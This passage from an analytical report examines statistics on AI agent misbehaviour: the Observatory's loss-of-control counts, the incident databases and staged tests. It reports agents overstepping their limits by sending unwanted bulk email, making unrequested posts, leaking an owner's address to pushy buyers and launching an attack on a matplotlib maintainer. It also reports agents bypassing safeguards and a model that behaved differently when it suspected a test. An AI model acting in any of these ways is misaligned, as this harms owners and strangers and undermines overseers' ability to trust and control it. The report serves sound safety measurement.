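Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge these alternatives. They also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts and estimated growth of about 47% a month. When they allowed for the volume of related posts, the estimate fell to about 27% a month (the daily growth coefficient fell from 0.013 to 0.008). The adjustment removes part of the effect of publicity, but the volume of posts only roughly measures how many agents are running or how readily their users share transcripts.

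Calculating a rate from the count would also require the missing total of tasks in which an AI system could have misbehaved, whether or not it did. Companies that host agents have at least part of this information in their logs. For OpenClaw agents on private computers, the records are scattered among thousands of owners and several model providers.

### July's increase and the disputed total

The Centre continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory. Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an unsigned summary, gives 306 incidents for July 2026, up 93.67% from an implied 158 in June. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) also reports more than 300 cases in July, and describes AI systems as deceiving users and bypassing safeguards at a "record pace".

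The comparison with June is correct, but July looks less exceptional next to the earlier study, which found 319 incidents in 32 days of February and March. That is 10.0 a day, compared with 9.9 in July. If the Observatory kept its method unchanged, the count fell by about half between early spring and June and then returned to its earlier level. If it had kept growing by 47% a month, July would have had roughly 1,900 incidents. The published figures therefore do not support a steady upward trend, though a change in the search or in how people use X could have hidden one.

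It is less clear what the larger total covers. Daily News gives 1,664 incidents by August without a starting date, while Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, reports more than 1,600 in 2026 alone. If the total includes the study's 698 incidents, the Observatory would have had to record about 190 a month between mid-March and the end of May. If it covers only 2026, the monthly figure would be nearer 280, assuming incidents were spread evenly over the middle of the study's period. Both are possible, so 1,664 is best treated as a cumulative total with an uncertain starting date.

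Most of the people who posted this year's cases were software developers using AI at work, according to Eastern Eye. That is another reason not to read the total as a count of personal agents that embarrassed their owners. The Observatory considers its figures an underestimate because they include only incidents that somebody noticed, recognised as important and posted on X. This is surely right for incidents of all kinds, but it doesn't show how many are missing.

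### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor cover a much wider range of incidents and rely heavily on news reports. Their totals differ from the Observatory's mainly because they count different things.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. The Observatory found 464 in June and July alone, even though the database also includes deepfakes, fraud and other harms in which the AI system may have done exactly what its user wanted. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort the database's reports into categories. By MIT's classification, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half the incidents. If that share held from May to July, only about 74 of the 148 incidents involved other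 kinds of systems, and personal agents would account for a fraction of those.

The database had added 101 incidents between August and October 2025, so its quarterly intake rose by 47% in nine months. Intake does not measure how many incidents happened in each quarter, because some events entered the database long after they first came to light (Atherton, 2025). A backlog or an extra editor could also raise the number of new entries even if incidents became no more frequent.

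Incident counts depend heavily on what is counted as one incident. The OECD's monitor has one entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), for the Centre's whole study of nearly 700 incidents, and another, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), for all of July's incidents. The Observatory counted about a thousand incidents across what these two entries cover. The OECD's monitor also has a single entry for the unrequested dating profiles, which an unknown number of agents created.

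This is reasonable for a news monitor, since each entry represents something journalists reported. But its totals aren't comparable with the Observatory's, and adding the two together would be misleading. In 2025 the monitor was adding about 330 reports a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, roughly ten times the AI Incident Database's pace that autumn. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to attract more attention. That could mean that AI has become safer relative to its use, or that newspapers now print far more about AI products and company finances.

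The two approaches probably err in opposite directions when counting public acts by personal agents. A search of X finds many private coding accidents but misses strangers who were affected by an agent and have no transcript. News coverage is more likely to include cases with outside victims, such as a man left waiting on a doorstep, than private accidents such as a deleted folder, but it includes only the memorable cases. A polite, unwanted email to a maintainer may appear in neither collection.

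### Tests with a known denominator

Staged tests can fill part of this gap because researchers know how many agents they ran, what instructions each had, and how often each worked without incident. They can also keep transcripts, which are missing from most cases that owners and journalists have reported.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw agents that worked in conditions close to those a permissive private owner would give them. The agents Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn shared one Discord server, and Doug and Mira shared another. The researchers used two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus and the open-weight Kimi K2.5. The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights. They could also change any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions.

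Each agent received instructions and feedback from its owner on Discord, where in some cases other people and agents could also write to it. It also handled its own email, and was supposed to answer routine messages and consult its owner about unusual or suspicious ones. The agent had to decide which messages were routine, so if it mistook a suspicious message for a routine one, it would have no reason to ask its owner about it.

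Bau Lab's website introduces an agent and describes its unsolicited emails to everyone in the lab. This agent is probably Mira, since David Bau co-wrote the paper. If so, at least one unrequested act in the test reached people other than the owner, although they worked in the lab running the agents. The website presents the agents as having worked out email for themselves, but Shapira and colleagues write that they encouraged the agents to open ProtonMail accounts, and that opening them took significant human help.

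The AI Village test, in which agents were asked to perform acts of kindness, provides a fuller record of contact with outsiders. This well-meant goal was enough to make the agents send unwanted email in bulk, without any provocation from a hostile stranger or tampering with their instructions. The test cannot show how many private owners set such goals.

### From staged pressure to ordinary use

Many tests put agents under deliberate pressure, for instance by having someone impersonate the owner or insist on an answer. To apply the results to ordinary use, one also needs to know how often such pressure occurs. If q is the share of conversations with pressure, the overall failure rate is:

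overall rate = q × rate under pressure + (1 − q) × rate without pressure

Suppose a laboratory tests the agent that Marta uses to sell her lawnmower. The agent gives away her address in 80 of 100 conversations with pushy buyers and in 2 of 100 with polite ones. If one real buyer in a thousand is pushy, the overall rate is 0.001 × 80% + 0.999 × 2%, or about 2.1%. If one in ten is pushy, it is 9.8%. Both rates are far below the 80% measured with pushy buyers, and the test doesn't show which is closer to the real rate for Marta's agent.

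The 80% does matter if someone sets out to get her address, because that person can choose to apply pressure and try again after a refusal. Staged tests that apply pressure are therefore good evidence of what a determined stranger could get from an agent, but much weaker evidence of what the agent will do overnight when nobody is pushing it. The matplotlib attack is closer to the second situation, since its apparent trigger was a polite refusal of a kind that maintainers issue every day.

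A test that finds no incidents can understate the risk. If Marta's agent has a chance p of making an unrequested post on each scheduled run, the probability that the laboratory sees none in 400 runs is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. At p = 0.75%, that is still about 5%, so a clean test cannot confidently rule out rates below 0.75%. At that rate, with OpenClaw's default heartbeat of 48 runs a day, Marta would find an unrequested post about every three days. Treating the runs as independent is also optimistic, because an agent that writes a bad instruction into its memory may repeat the mistake in every later run.

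Tests have further weaknesses, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues give as a reason for collecting real cases. A model may behave differently if its input suggests a test, and some experimenters write prompts that all but invite bad behaviour. The first problem can also occur in real use. The researchers found transcripts in which Google's Gemini, in its reasoning, treated an ordinary conversation as a test and adjusted its answers accordingly.

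Comparisons within a single test are more useful than the absolute rates. A laboratory could give one group of agents the rule "ask before posting" in AGENTS.md, give another the same rule in a conversation, and build an approval step into the software of a third. If all three groups faced the same rejected pull request a few hundred times, the differences would show how much each safeguard helped under those conditions, even if the rates differed from those on private owners' computers.
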